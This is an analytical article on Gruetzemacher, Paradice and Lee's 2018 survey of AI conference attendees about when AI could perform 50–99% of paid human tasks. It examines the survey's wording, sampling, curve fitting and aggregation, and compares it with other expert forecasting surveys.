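# Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee's survey of AI practitioners on extreme labor displacement

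## What the survey asked, and whom

In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, of Auburn University's business school in Alabama, surveyed people attending three artificial intelligence conferences about how much paid human work AI could do, and when. In their best-known result, published in the 2019 preprint *Forecasting Transformative AI*, the median forecasts gave a 50% chance that AI systems would be capable of 90% of the tasks people are paid to do within 25 years of the survey (by 2043), and of 99% within 50 years (by 2068). A journal article on the same survey followed in December 2020, with a different title and terminology.

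Polls of AI researchers about human-level AI go back to 1972. AI Impacts, a research project that collects such forecasts, describes an early poll reported by the computer scientist Donald Michie on its page *Michie Survey*. The 67 British and American specialists polled split into three groups of roughly similar size, which expected human-level machines in 20 years, in 50 years, or later. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, knew of 19 surveys on the question, which defined human-level AI in different ways.

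Gruetzemacher and his co-authors wanted respondents to forecast milestones that were nearer and easier to grasp than human-level AI. Progress towards human-level AI could change speed because of AI that helps to develop AI, a state programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, or a sudden fall in the price of computing. A researcher who builds specialised systems may forecast human-level AI without considering any of these. They therefore asked when AI would reach given shares of paid work. They defined "transformative AI" as AI that transforms society by replacing people in at least 50% of economically useful work, but kept the term out of the questionnaire, along with "artificial general intelligence" and similar terms. This spared respondents an argument over terminology, though it probably made less difference to those attending a conference in Prague with "human-level" in its name.

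### Human tasks and feasibility

Our World in Data's *AI timelines* (2023), an overview of expert forecasts, reproduces the key wording in an appendix. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee defined human tasks as "all unique tasks that humans are currently paid to do" and distinguished them from jobs. For example, AI might do half of a lawyer's typical tasks without ever replacing the lawyer entirely. Respondents gave the number of years until they expected AI systems to "collectively be able to accomplish 99% of human tasks" (or 90%, or 50%), with the performance of "a typical human" as the standard. The question ended with the instruction "Think feasibility."

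That instruction separates feasibility from labor displacement. A task counts as soon as AI could do it well enough, even if nobody uses AI for it. Whether people then lose paid work depends on the price of the AI, the law, what customers will accept, and what employers do with the time they save. A law firm whose software handles half of its lawyers' tasks might keep half the lawyers, or keep all of them and take on twice the cases. The wording also sets no limit on cost, so a system that drafts contracts competently at ten times a lawyer's fee would still count.

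It makes sense to ask AI researchers only about feasibility, since most of them have no special knowledge of wages or regulation. But the definition doesn't specify whether a "typical human" is a typical member of the occupation or a typical member of the public, who cannot perform surgery. (Zhang and her colleagues, in their own 2019 survey, specified the median person paid to do the task.) The word "currently" also limits the tasks to those of 2018. This gives all respondents the same target but leaves out any new work people take up later, which matters a lot to anyone interested in employment.

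The percentages are a bigger problem because the authors gave no rule for counting or weighting tasks. Percentages do let respondents express partial automation, which a question about human-level AI cannot do. "Unique" suggests that each kind of task counts once, however many people do it. In an economy with ten kinds of task, where driving takes up half of all paid hours, a machine that can only drive would cover 10% of the unique tasks and 50% of the hours. Two respondents with identical beliefs about the technology could therefore give very different years for "50% of human tasks".

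An AI's score can depend heavily on which task list is used. The usual list is O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) counts 18,796 task statements in it across 923 occupations, and keeps 2,131 after filtering for fairly frequent tasks that workers can finish on a computer. An AI that could do all of those tasks, and only those, would score 100% on the short list and 11% on the full one. On the full list, the gap between the survey's 99% scenarios and complete coverage is about 188 task statements. The score also depends on how tasks are weighted. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) weights each task by its importance when computing an occupation's score, so that central tasks count for more.

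Zhang and colleagues referred their respondents to O\*NET for the list of economically relevant tasks. Probably few of them looked at it, so the list may have constrained their answers less than one would hope. But later readers can check a forecast against it, and the 2018 survey has no equivalent.

### The questionnaire

The questionnaire had sixteen questions. Four asked for the respondent's first name, last name, employer and job title, and another four were for calibration. The remaining eight were the substantive questions, which the authors had refined in interviews with machine learning specialists.

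The calibration questions asked for probabilities of near-term events, so that the answers could later be checked against what happened. Some of the events were still in the future when the preprint came out, and the authors did not score the answers. The idea is good because a survey otherwise has few ways to distinguish good forecasters from confident ones. But it assumes that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to a question about 2068. Zhang and colleagues, who collected short-range and long-range forecasts from the same people in 2019, still listed that link as something to investigate once the dates for enough of their milestones had passed.

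Six of the content questions were about human tasks. Respondents first estimated the share of these tasks that AI could feasibly do at present, in five years and in ten years, giving a single number for each. This format is quick to answer but doesn't show how sure the respondent is. The estimates for the present are the most revealing because they involve hardly any forecasting. They ran across the whole scale, although respondents were all looking at the same technology in the same summer, so they were disagreeing about the meaning of "task" or "feasible" at least as much as about AI.

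Five scenarios followed. For each one, respondents gave the number of years until they would assign it a probability of 10%, 50% and 90%:

| Share of human tasks | Many AI systems collectively ("narrow") | One AI system ("broadly capable") |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | asked | not asked |
| 90% | asked | asked |
| 99% | asked | asked |

The authors deliberately left the cell empty because they could not picture a broadly capable system that was feasible for only half of human tasks. In the preprint they describe a narrow system as one made for a particular task or class of tasks, and a broadly capable system as a single algorithm that serves for a wide variety. This distinction let them ask separately about K. Eric Drexler's picture of advanced AI as a large collection of specialised services with no general agent at the centre. However, respondents never saw the word "narrow". They read only about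 AI systems working collectively, a description that one very general system would also satisfy. A consistent respondent therefore could not date the narrow scenario later than the broadly capable one at the same percentage.

The scenarios appeared in ascending order over three pages, from 50% to 99%. Starting with the easiest case helps respondents keep their answers consistent and avoids opening with the most remote scenario. It also invites anchoring, where people adjust too little from the first number. Someone who has just written that AI will manage 60% of tasks in ten years has nearly answered the next page's question about 50%, and may then add a decade or two for 90%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, list the sequence of earlier questions in their own survey among the possible reasons for a gap of more than sixty years between two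 of their results. Nobody can measure the effect of order in the 2018 survey because all respondents saw the scenarios in the same order.

Respondents typed their numbers of years into open fields, which avoided the hint a menu of ranges would have given about what the researchers considered reasonable. But open fields also allow enormous answers, which can pull the mean far above the median. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents estimated the years until a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median was 70 years and the mean about 784,000, according to Adamczewski's reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). An earlier survey, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, had capped answers at 5,000 years and offered "never" as an option. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors did neither, but afterwards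 they treated any answer above 5,000 years as "never", which some respondents confirmed in the comment boxes was what they had meant.

For the five scenarios, every respondent got the fixed-probability question. The alternative, the fixed-years question, names a date and asks how likely the event is by then. The two should produce the same curve, but in other surveys the fixed-probability question has produced earlier dates. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the 50% point for machines outdoing people at every task was 17 years off among respondents given fixed probabilities and 34 years off among those given fixed years. In Zhang's survey the corresponding years were 2050 and 2070, according to Our World in Data. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee had so few respondents that there was a reason not to split the sample, but without a comparison group they cannot estimate a correction.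 If the effect was similarly large in 2018, the question format explains a good part of why the 25-year and 50-year medians are so short.

The last page concerned computing power. It showed a chart from the AI company OpenAI in which the computation used to train milestone AI systems had doubled every 3.5 months over the previous six years. Respondents gave the probability that this trend would continue for five years and for ten, then judged how much AI progress would speed up if all researchers had unlimited computing. The chart gave everyone the same starting information. Its logarithmic scale showed exponential growth as a straight line, which is easy to extend. Continuing the trend would multiply computation by about 145,000 in five years and about 21 billion in ten, but it is not known how many respondents calculated these figures.

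### The people who answered

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee approached attendees at random at two large back-to-back conferences in Stockholm from 10 to 19 July 2018, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). They did the same in August at the Joint Multi-Conference on Human-Level Artificial Intelligence (HLAI) in Prague. Attendees who agreed gave an email address and received a link to the survey, then two reminders if they had not finished. The researchers collected 406 addresses and received 203 responses, 164 of them complete.

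The overall completion rate of 40.4% is right. The rates that Gruetzemacher and colleagues print for the separate conferences do not match their own counts:

| Conference | Addresses | Complete responses | Printed rate | Rate from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML and IJCAI | 286 | 119 | 37.5% | 41.6% |
| HLAI | 120 | 45 | 50.6% | 37.5% |
| Total | 406 | 164 | 40.4% | 40.4% |

The mistake could be in either the counts or the printed rates. A split of 317 addresses in Stockholm and 89 in Prague also adds up to 406, and it would produce both printed rates. The discrepancy doesn't affect the forecasts, but it leaves unclear which group had the higher response rate, because the counts favor Stockholm and the printed rates favor Prague.

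The 40% response rate is not directly comparable to the 20% that Zhang and colleagues achieved. Zhang's team wrote to all 2,652 authors who had published at two conferences, whereas the 406 people in the 2018 survey had already said yes when asked in person. The preprint does not report how many people said no, so the true response rate is lower than 40% by an unknown amount. Zhang's team could also compare respondents with non-respondents, and found that respondents had somewhat lower citation records and more often worked in universities. That comparison is not possible for the people who declined in person at a conference.

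Sampling attendees instead of authors brings in engineers, executives and company founders who may never publish, some of whom probably know more than academics do about what works outside the laboratory. It misses researchers who couldn't attend for lack of money, a visa or childcare, and it misses fields that mostly meet elsewhere. Robotics is the most obvious omission, since so much paid work is physical. According to the preprint, only seven respondents were women. In Zhang's survey 91% of respondents were men, so the field itself is mostly male, but the 2018 sample seems to have been even more so.

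The Prague conference supplied 27% of the complete responses. Marek Rosa, whose company GoodAI organised it, wrote in *Reflections on the Human-Level AI Conference 2018* that over 500 people came, and that the event combined three established research conferences with a "Future of AI" track for a wider audience. The Czech weekly Technický týdeník announced the public part for 24 and 25 August. People recruited there were therefore not necessarily researchers. The authors dealt with this partly by using job titles to identify seven of the 164 respondents as non-experts, including people in sales, human resources and journalism, and set them aside when analysing differences between groups. This did not address self-selection. People who travel to a conference on human-level AI presumably think the goal is within reach, and the Prague respondents did forecast shorter timelines than those from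 Stockholm.

### From "transformative AI" to "labor displacement"

When the survey was published in the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, the preprint's "experts" became "practitioners" and its "transformative AI" became "labor-displacing AI". The new audience was people who study the future of work. The keywords of *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* include "work futures" and "technological unemployment", and Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2020) end the abstract by urging those researchers to take the extreme scenarios more seriously. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a doctoral dissertation from July of the same year, Gruetzemacher (2020) still treats the survey as one of several methods for forecasting transformative AI, and adds that the results bear on the limits of future-of-work research.

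"Practitioners" suits a sample of students, engineers, founders and academics, but "labor displacement" is harder to defend. One of the article's highlights gives the HLAI attendees' median as 15 years to a 50% probability of "90% labor displacement from AI", although they had answered a question about what AI could do and had been told to think of feasibility. Another highlight refers to AI systems that "outperform humans" at 90% of human tasks, when the question required only that they match a typical human.

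The preprint, like the later article, blurred the distinction between AI capability and job displacement. Its definition of transformative AI referred to replacing humans in economically useful work, but its questions measured capability. The preprint also said that, by design, the study led to no conclusions about economic impact, and the questions were the same in 2020. A respondent could have answered "25 years" for 90% of human tasks and, without contradiction, expected as many people to be in paid work in 2043 as in 2018.

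## How the answers became forecasts

The median respondent thought that AI could already do 21.5% of human tasks in 2018, and expected it to manage 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report the following results for the five scenarios in the preprint, counted in years from the survey:

| Scenario | Median, 10% probability | Median, 50% probability | Median, 90% probability | Mean, 50% probability |
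|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, narrow | 5 | 10 | 28.5 | 22.0 |
| 90% of tasks, narrow | 10 | 25 | 50 | 65.2 |
| 90% of tasks, broadly capable | 15 | 32.5 | 60 | 60.6 |
| 99% of tasks, narrow | 25 | 50 | 99 | 78.1 |
| 99% of tasks, broadly capable | 30 | 50 | 100 | 106.2 |

Each entry is a separate median or mean, so perhaps no single respondent answered 10, 25 and 50 years for 90% narrow.

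The two sets of answers are fairly consistent. Shares of 40% in five years and 60% in ten imply that AI would pass 50% after about seven and a half years, while the median answer for that scenario was ten. At the same pace of four percentage points a year, AI would reach 90% after 17.5 years. The median answer was 25 years, with another 25 to get from 90% to 99%, so respondents evidently expected the remaining tasks to be much harder.

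In the preprint, Gruetzemacher and his co-authors also noted that the estimates for the present and for five years ahead had a tail of high values, while those for ten years ahead had a tail of low ones. They took this shift as a sign of "some sort of consensus" about rapid progress. But a percentage cannot exceed 100, so once the median reaches 60, answers can fall further below it than above it. The tail could therefore shift from high values to low ones without any growth in agreement.

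One figure in the journal abstract conflicts with the table. The abstract gives median forecasts of 10 years for a 10% probability of AI automating 90% of human tasks, and 15 years for the same probability at 99%. The preprint also has 10 years for 90% of tasks, but it has 25 or 30 years for 99%, depending on the type of system. Its only 15-year forecast is for the broadly capable system at 90% of tasks, so the figure may be mislabeled in the abstract. A reanalysis could also have changed the number, but it would have had to bring the 10%-probability forecast forward by at least ten years without changing the 50% one. The discrepancy is unresolved, and it matters to anyone quoting the survey because the abstract puts a 10% chance of near-total automation in 2033, while the preprint puts it in 2043 or 2048.

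### Medians and means

For 90% narrow, the median date for a 50% probability is 25 years away and the mean is 65. Among 150 respondents, one answer at the 5,000-year limit adds about 33 years to the mean and hardly affects the median. No answer can lower the mean as much, because none can be below zero.

The mean for the 90% narrow scenario (65 years) is even later than the mean for the 90% broadly capable scenario (61 years), though no consistent respondent could put them in that order. Some respondents may have contradicted themselves. The two means may also cover slightly different people, since eight respondents answered "never" for the broadly capable system and only six for the narrow ones. Someone who answered 3,000 years for the narrow scenario and "never" for the broadly capable one would count only in the narrow mean, and would raise it by about 20 years.

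### Fitting a curve to each respondent

To say how likely a scenario is by 2040, for example, one needs a probability for every year, and each respondent supplied only three points. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors filled in the rest by fitting a gamma distribution to each respondent's answers, as Grace, Salvatier and colleagues had done in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). A gamma distribution covers only positive numbers and has a long tail to the right, which suits waiting times. It has two parameters. The shape, k, determines how lopsided the distribution is, and the scale, θ, stretches it along the time axis. With k = 3, the probability that the event has happened by year t is

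F(t) = 1 − e^(−x) (1 + x + x²/2), where x = t/θ.

A respondent might answer 10, 25 and 50 years for the 10%, 50% and 90% probabilities. The 50% year is then 2.5 times the 10% year, and the 90% year is twice the 50% year. Changing a gamma curve's scale multiplies all three years by the same factor, so these ratios depend only on its shape. A curve of shape 3 has similar ratios, 2.43 and 1.99. With a scale of 9.35, it reaches 10% after 10.3 years, 50% after 25 and 90% after 49.8.

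The same curve gives probabilities of 9.4%, 50.0% and 90.2% at the respondent's three dates, already very close to the intended 10%, 50% and 90%. The least-squares method adjusts the curve's shape and scale to minimise the sum of the squared differences between the curve's probabilities and the intended ones.

The median answers for 99% narrow are harder to fit: 25, 50 and 99 years for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. The years roughly double at each step, and no gamma curve does that. A curve with a shape of 4.5 matches the 25 and the 50 but reaches 90% after 88 years instead of 99. A shape of about 3 matches the 50 and the 99 but reaches 10% after 21 years instead of 25. The curve has only two parameters, so it can match any two of the points but misses the third.

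The published results seem to show this compromise. For 99% narrow, the aggregate forecast reaches probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% after 22, 50 and 97 years. The gap between the forecast and the median answers is proportionally larger for 50% narrow, where the forecast reaches 10% after 3.4 years and the median answer was five. For 90% narrow, all three points are within about half a year of the medians.

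Grace and her colleagues still fitted curves this way in their 2023 survey, and Adamczewski criticised the method when he reanalysed their data. He argued that the gamma curve overrides what respondents said and that they had never justified choosing it. He also objected to measuring the error in plain probabilities, which counts a gap of five percentage points the same at 50% and at 99%. When a gamma curve cannot fit all three points, this method tends to match two and ignore the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, cutting the chance of failure from one in ten to one in 5,000. He judged more than 15% of the fits to be extremely poor.

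But when he used flexible curves that passed through all three points, the aggregate forecast barely changed. He did not fully understand why, though he noted that most of the individual fits were acceptable. The 2018 survey had only about 150 usable respondents per scenario, far fewer than the 2023 survey, so errors in individual fits may cancel out less. The choice of curve is still probably a minor source of error compared with the wording and format of the questions.

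### Combining the curves

The method of combining the curves matters more. Suppose three respondents' curves give probabilities of 5%, 10% and 90% for some future year. The average is 35% and the median is 10%. If the third probability were 50% instead, the average would fall to about 22%, but the median would still be 10%.

Grace and her colleagues average the respondents' probabilities. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee instead took the median probability for each year, a method from *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (Hora, Fransen and colleagues, 2013). Averaging makes sense if each respondent is equally likely to be right, because a confident respondent's forecast should then affect the result even when the others disagree. The median shows what the middle of the group believes, and a few extreme forecasts cannot move it far.

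Hora and colleagues showed that the median of experts' forecasts is better calibrated than the average when the experts are independent and individually well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. AI researchers who read the same papers and attend the same conferences are not very independent, and nobody knew in 2018 whether they were well calibrated about events decades away. The theorem therefore only weakly supports using the median here.

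A third method is to average the years at each probability. According to *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, this always produces a narrower distribution than averaging the probabilities. Averaging years works badly when a few respondents give enormous numbers, as the 65-year mean for 90% narrow shows. However, Adamczewski found that taking the median of the years gives the same curve as taking the median of the probabilities.

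He also compared the median with the average of the probabilities for several questions from the 2023 survey. The median curve always started lower and later overtook the average, which made the forecasts look more certain. If the same pattern holds for the 2018 answers, averaging would have made the 10% dates earlier and the 90% dates later. The journal abstract uses the early 10% dates to argue for taking extreme scenarios seriously, so using the median probably weakened that argument.

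The preprint's graphs show a 95% confidence band around each aggregate forecast. The authors calculated the bands by bootstrapping, which means drawing 10,000 random samples from the respondents, with repetition, and recomputing the curve for each one. The bands show how much the forecast depends on who happened to be in the sample. They do not show the range of respondents' answers, which is much wider, or include any error that all respondents share.

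### Respondents who answered "never"

A gamma curve eventually rises to 100%, so it cannot represent an answer that a scenario will never happen. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee left these answers out. Of the 164 complete responses, 15 included such an answer for each of the 99% scenarios, eight for 90% broadly capable, six for 90% narrow and five for 50% narrow. The researchers also excluded a few answers that were blank or in the wrong order.

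Dropping the "never" answers makes the forecasts earlier, because those answers belong after all the others. For the 99% scenarios, 149 finite answers remain. The median of all 164 respondents lies between the 82nd and 83rd answers, at about the 55th percentile of the 149. The correct median is therefore somewhat later than the published 50 years, unless enough people answered exactly 50 to keep it there. For the 90% narrow scenario, the median moves only to the 52nd percentile, so the 25-year result probably changes little.

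The omission would have mattered more if the authors had averaged probabilities. With fifteen curves fixed at zero, the average could never exceed 91%, and it would not reach 90% until far in the future. Grace and colleagues kept such answers in their 2023 survey by setting them to 100 million years, which would also have worked in 2018. They found that the exact number made no difference.

### The difference between the conferences

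Gruetzemacher and his co-authors used regression to find out which respondents gave earlier dates. For each scenario, they modeled the logarithm of the respondent's 50% year and the logarithm of the spread, which is the 90% year minus the 10% year. Taking logarithms reduces the influence of very large answers and makes equal ratios count equally, so 10 years against 20 counts the same as 50 against 100. The explanatory variables were occupational role, region of residence, conference and gender.

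They estimated the two equations jointly, with a method called seemingly unrelated regressions, because a respondent with an unusually late date will often have an unusually wide spread too. Two ordinary regressions would have given the same coefficients, because both equations contain the same explanatory variables.

The conference a respondent attended was the only variable with a consistent effect. If the logarithms are natural, as is the default in R, which the authors used, the coefficients for attending the HLAI conference in Prague can be converted into ratios by exponentiating them. For 90% narrow, the coefficient is −0.676 and e^(−0.676) is 0.51, so a respondent in Prague gave about half as many years as a comparable one in Stockholm.

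| Scenario | Coefficient for the 50% year | p-value | 50% year, Prague relative to Stockholm | Spread, Prague relative to Stockholm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, narrow | −0.378 | 0.061 | 69% | 59% |
| 90% of tasks, narrow | −0.676 | 0.002 | 51% | 43% |
| 90% of tasks, broadly capable | −0.687 | <0.001 | 50% | 49% |
| 99% of tasks, narrow | −0.624 | 0.002 | 54% | 54% |
| 99% of tasks, broadly capable | −0.774 | <0.001 | 46% | 47% |

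If the logarithms were base 10, the Prague respondents would have given only a fifth as many years for 90% narrow. That is hard to reconcile with their published median of 15 years, compared with 25 for the whole sample. But the estimate of half as many years is approximate, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, of about a third to about three quarters.

The result for 50% narrow is weak, since its p-value of 0.061 misses the usual threshold of 0.05. In the preprint's abstract, the authors still describe the conference's effect as significant for all forecasts. They are more careful in the journal abstract, where they report similar forecasts for the current decade and significantly shorter ones for the more extreme scenarios.

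In both versions the authors add that the Prague respondents were less uncertain, or "more precise". Their answers did span fewer years, but much of that follows from their earlier dates. Halving every answer, from 10, 25 and 50 years to 5, 12.5 and 25, also halves the spread, but the forecast is no more certain in proportional terms. For three of the five scenarios, the spread shrinks by almost exactly the same proportion as the 50% year. For the other two, 50% and 90% narrow, it is about 15% smaller than the earlier dates would explain.

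Together, the variables in the regressions explain only 6% to 16% of the variance in answers, depending on the scenario and the quantity. The conference someone attended helps predict their answer, but two people at the same conference could still give answers decades apart.

### Selection or expertise

The Prague respondents may have given earlier dates because they were optimists to begin with, or because they knew more about general AI. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* makes the case for the first explanation. People who expect AI to progress quickly are more likely to enter the field, and those who think human-level AI is near are more likely to work on it. Both steps select for optimism regardless of how much people know.

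AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* had already reported the same gap in public statements made since 2000. The median prediction from researchers working on artificial general intelligence was 2033, against 2051 for other AI researchers. The difference grows from about five years among the most optimistic members of each group to at least 60 among the least optimistic. This is roughly what one would expect if one group's waiting times were a fixed fraction of the other's, as in the 2018 regression.

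The gap's recurrence does not show what causes it, and AI Impacts concedes that expertise is hard to rule out. People who work on general systems may have noticed something that specialists in, say, medical imaging have missed, so a selected group can still be right. There is also some evidence that optimism about AI was justified. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, participants underestimated AI progress, and the error was larger among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records.

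The 2018 results slightly favor selection as the explanation. If the Prague respondents' advantage were special knowledge of general systems, their answers should have differed most from the others' on the broadly capable scenarios. At 90% of tasks, the ratio is about a half for both types of system. At 99%, it is a little lower for the broadly capable system, but the difference is well within the margin of error. General optimism would produce this pattern, but so would broader insight into AI progress.

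Grace and colleagues found in their 2016 survey that neither citations nor seniority predicted a researcher's forecast for human-level AI, and occupational role made no consistent difference in the 2018 survey. But citations and job titles are poor measures of how well someone understands the path to general AI. It would be a mistake to discard the Prague answers as biased or to prefer them as better informed. The headline medians depend on the mix of conferences, and with fewer people from Prague, the 25-year median for 90% narrow would probably have been longer.

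### The "naive calibration" check

The researchers could not yet score all the calibration questions, so they looked instead for answers of 0% or 100%, which they assumed nobody without inside information should give for a future event. They found that 41 of the 157 experts had given at least one such answer, and added a variable to the regressions that separated these 41 from the rest.

Whether respondents had avoided 0% and 100% made no significant difference to the 50% year in any scenario. It did predict the spread for the two 99% scenarios, where the group coded as 1 had a spread 1.7 to 1.8 times as wide. The preprint does not specify which group that was. A wider spread would make sense for the people who had avoided 0% and 100%, because cautious forecasters should give wider ranges, but it would be puzzling for the other group.

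The shortcut is also crude. One question was whether level-five autonomous vehicles, which can drive themselves anywhere without human help, would be available by the end of 2021. A respondent who thought this had a 1% chance and rounded down to 0% would fail the check, while one who said 95% would pass.

The conference effect remained for the four more extreme scenarios. Its p-values all rise in the paper's tables, from 0.061 to 0.116 for 50% narrow, although Gruetzemacher and his co-authors write that they fell slightly. They found the clearest improvement in the 99% broadly capable scenario, where the share of variance explained rose by 1.9 percentage points for the 50% year and 5.8 for the spread. However, the starting values printed for that scenario match those for 99% narrow to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors called the results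 inconclusive and recommended testing the technique in a more carefully designed experiment.

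## How the results compare with Grace et al. and other surveys

Comparing surveys from different years first requires converting forecasts from numbers of years into calendar dates. The 2018 medians for AI systems that collectively do 50%, 90% and 99% of human tasks were 10, 25 and 50 years, or 2028, 2043 and 2068, whereas an answer of "50 years" in a 2016 survey meant 2066.

Two surveys can produce different dates even when their respondents agree about AI. The surveys may differ in their threshold (90% of tasks, or all of them), standard of performance (as good as a typical person, or better and cheaper), question format, recruitment or method of combining answers.

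The table below covers surveys from 2012 to 2026. Müller and Bostrom ran the oldest in 2012 and 2013 and report it in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). Computer scientist Toby Walsh ran another in 2017. The newest results come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Dates in brackets come only from fixed-probability questions, the only format in the 2018 survey.

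| Survey | Threshold | Standard of performance | Question format | Sample | Aggregation | Year of 50% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions | At least a typical human | Fixed-probability | AI experts | Median | Between 2035 and 2050 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Every task | Better and cheaper than human workers | Both | 352 authors | Average of probabilities | 2061 (2054) |
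| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Every occupation | Better and cheaper than human workers | Both | A subset of the 352 | Average of probabilities | 2138 |
| Walsh, 2017 | Close to the 2016 "every task" question | Close to the 2016 question | Fixed-probability | AI and robotics experts | Median | 2061 (AI), 2065 (robotics) |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 90% of human tasks | At least a typical human | Fixed-probability | 164 conference attendees | Median | 2043 |
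| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 99% of human tasks | At least a typical human | Fixed-probability | 164 conference attendees | Median | 2068 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Over 90% of O\*NET tasks | Better than the median person paid to do the task | Both | 289 authors | Median curve parameters | 2060 (2050) |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every task | Better and cheaper than human workers | Both | 1,714 authors | Average of probabilities | 2047 (2040) |
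| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every occupation | Better and cheaper than human workers | Both | 774 authors | Average of probabilities | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than the 90th-percentile professional, at up to five times the cost | Year, assuming it happens before 2100 | Expert panel | Median | 2050 |

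The range in the top row comes from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) and covers all the earlier surveys AI Impacts knew of. Müller and Bostrom's definition is the closest in the table to the 2018 question about 90% of tasks. Both use the same format and take a "typical human" as the standard. The 2018 answer of 2043 falls inside the top row's range.

The 2018 sample probably missed many roboticists. Walsh's results help address this weakness, because the median forecast of his roboticists was only four years later than that of his AI experts. Grace and colleagues describe Walsh's question as almost identical to their own, and they took the similarity between his results and theirs as a sign that machine learning researchers are not unusual within AI.

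### Two questions, 77 years apart

In 2016, Grace and her colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before. Of the 1,634 they invited, 352 (21%) responded. The invitation did not mention the survey's subject, so that people with strong views about the future of AI would not be more likely to take part.

Most respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Together, they gave it a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45, or by 2061. A smaller group estimated when full automation of labor would arrive, which applies the same standard to every occupation. They gave it a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122, or by 2138.

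The two dates should be nearly the same. If they differ, HLMI should come later, as AI Impacts points out, because occupations presumably cover only some of the tasks people do.

The order of the questions is the most likely explanation. Respondents in the full automation group had already estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, as well as an occupation they chose themselves as likely to be among the last. In the fixed-probability format, their medians for the chosen occupation were 50, 100 and 200 years for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. For full automation, the next question, they were 50, 90 and 200 years. Respondents seem to have largely repeated their previous answer, and the 50% median even fell by ten years, although full automation cannot happen before the chosen occupation is automated.

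The HLMI group had no such prompt and could picture a very capable machine. Their median was 40 years, ten years sooner than the other group's median for automating AI researchers alone. The gap was larger in the fixed-years format, where the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation.

Grace and colleagues, who found the same gap in 2022 and 2023, do not know what causes it. They also mention that only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but this probably explains little of the gap. To move the median from 40 years to 90, respondents would have had to put the chance of a permanent collapse of science at roughly 40%.

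The gap is a serious problem for any survey that uses a single wording. Grace and her colleagues asked in two ways, so they know that their result can move by 77 years depending on the wording. The 2018 questionnaire resembles their HLMI question in asking about tasks, and their occupation questions in building up step by step. It used only one wording, so nobody can say how far another would have moved its dates.

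### What the question format does

The effect of the format is smaller but more consistent. In the 2016 survey, the fixed-probability format gave 2054 for HLMI and the fixed-years format gave 2068, according to Our World in Data, which read both dates off a chart. In the raw answers that AI Impacts published, respondents asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 40 years, but those asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median of 30%, not the 50% that would have been consistent.

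Zhang and colleagues found that the question format can change the direction of a trend. In 2019 they resurveyed people who had taken the 2016 survey and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers about HLMI. Among the 22 with fixed-years questions, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. Among the 27 with fixed-probability questions, the median forecast shortened from 47 years to 40. The samples are tiny, and only the fixed-years change was statistically significant.

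Zhang and her colleagues also estimated the effect by regression. They write that fixed-probability questions shortened the waiting time by 57%, but the correct figure is about 43%, because they appear to have read a logarithmic coefficient of −0.570 as a percentage.

Nobody has shown which format gives better forecasts, so Grace and her colleagues average the two. Averaging made the waiting time 18% longer than the fixed-probability answer in the 2016 survey and 32% longer in Zhang's. The same increases would move the 2018 survey's date for 90% of tasks from 2043 to roughly between 2048 and 2051, and its date for 99% from 2068 to roughly between 2077 and 2084.

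### Whether 2068 differs from 2061

On the published figures, the 2018 respondents expected AI to do 99% of human tasks by 2068, seven years after Grace's respondents expected HLMI. But the 2061 date for HLMI combines both question formats and averages probabilities, while the 2068 date does neither. The aggregation method alone changes the dates somewhat. When Zhang and her colleagues reanalysed Grace's 2016 answers with their own method, the 50% date moved from 2061 to 2058 and the 10% date from 2025 to 2032.

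It is fairer to compare raw medians from fixed-probability questions:

| Milestone | 10% probability | 50% probability | 90% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, asked in 2016 | 2031 | 2056 | 2116 |
| 99% of human tasks (narrow), asked in 2018 | 2043 | 2068 | 2117 |
| Full automation of labor, asked in 2016 | 2066 | 2106 | 2216 |

The gap at 50% grows to 12 years, with the easier milestone forecast later. Doing 99% of tasks as well as a typical person, at any cost, is easier than doing all of them better and more cheaply, so it should come first. Pessimism among the 2018 respondents is an unlikely reason, given the early dates from Prague. Anchoring on the previous scenario is a more likely explanation. After answering 25 years for 90% of tasks, respondents may well have chosen 50 as the next round number that felt different enough.

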